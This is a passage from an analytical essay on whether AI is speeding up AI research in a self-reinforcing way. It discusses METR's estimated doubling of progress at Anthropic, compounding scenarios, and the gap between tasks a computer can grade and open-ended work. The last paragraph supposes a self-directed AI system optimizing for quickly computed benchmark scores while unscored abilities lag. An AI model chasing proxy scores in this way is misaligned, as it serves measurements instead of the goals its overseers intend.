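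Naam wrote before METR's assessment appeared. A doubling of the pace at Anthropic, caused mostly by AI, would be a stronger effect than many people had expected. According to Zvi, the AI forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But a large speed-up doesn't necessarily mean a strong feedback loop. Compilers made coding several times faster, and that gain didn't keep growing.

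Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year depends on the acceleration compounding, with researchers getting more and more help as the models improve. Her argument about diminishing returns makes this more plausible. The number of human researchers is growing at roughly its old rate, so if AI's help had stayed the same, diminishing returns should have started to slow progress. A pace that stays at twice its old level suggests that AI's help is still growing.

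Even if automation speeds up AI progress, the pace may not keep rising. Suppose a year's worth of progress at the old pace now takes six months. If each further year's worth takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the first three take about 13 months, and all later ones together take only about seven months more. If each takes the same six months, ten years' worth takes five years. If each takes 1.35 times as long as the one before, the third already takes 11 months. All three patterns could produce about the same average acceleration over the past year, even though the later pace of progress would be very different.

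A single year of data can barely distinguish a one-time speed-up from one that feeds itself. METR says it may have underestimated the acceleration, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, but those measurements are not public. To be confident that the speed-up was feeding itself, outsiders would need to see the pace at Anthropic rise from two to, say, three times the old rate without a matching increase in chips or staff.

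### Faster progress at what

AECI measures tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. METR's estimate of a doubling applies only to these tasks, and METR was less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader work that is harder to specify. METR notes that the focus on tasks that are easy to check may exaggerate the gain, but also that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. Anthropic's models are also approaching full marks on many of the index's benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

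The pace of AGI could depend entirely on the tasks that the index leaves out. Suppose that, without any speed-up, AI would need six years to master the remaining work that a computer can grade and eight years to master the rest, with both improving at the same time. AGI would then be eight years away. Doubling the pace of progress on the work a computer can grade would cut its six years to three, but AGI would still be eight years away unless progress on the rest sped up too.

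Some of the speed-up probably reaches the second kind. AI that makes experiments cheaper can help researchers look for better ways to train judgement, or for the ideas that LeCun and Chollet think are missing. In METR's tests of whether models could design useful evaluations, results went from clearly bad to borderline in a year, so this kind of work is improving as well. But the argument from acceleration depends on it improving faster than it used to, and nobody has measured whether it is. Naam expects AI to become superhuman first in fields where answers can be checked almost perfectly, such as formal mathematics, and doesn't think this will automatically give it superhuman judgement elsewhere.

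A self-sustaining loop could widen the gap between AI's performance on well-specified tasks and on open-ended work. An AI system that chooses its own experiments needs some measure of success, and the measures it can calculate quickly are mostly scores on well-specified tasks. If it optimizes for those scores, it might become extremely good at designing AI systems that do well on them, while abilities without a score improve only by accident. People could prevent this by building good measures of open-ended work, but they would have to do so at a human pace unless AI was already good at judging it.
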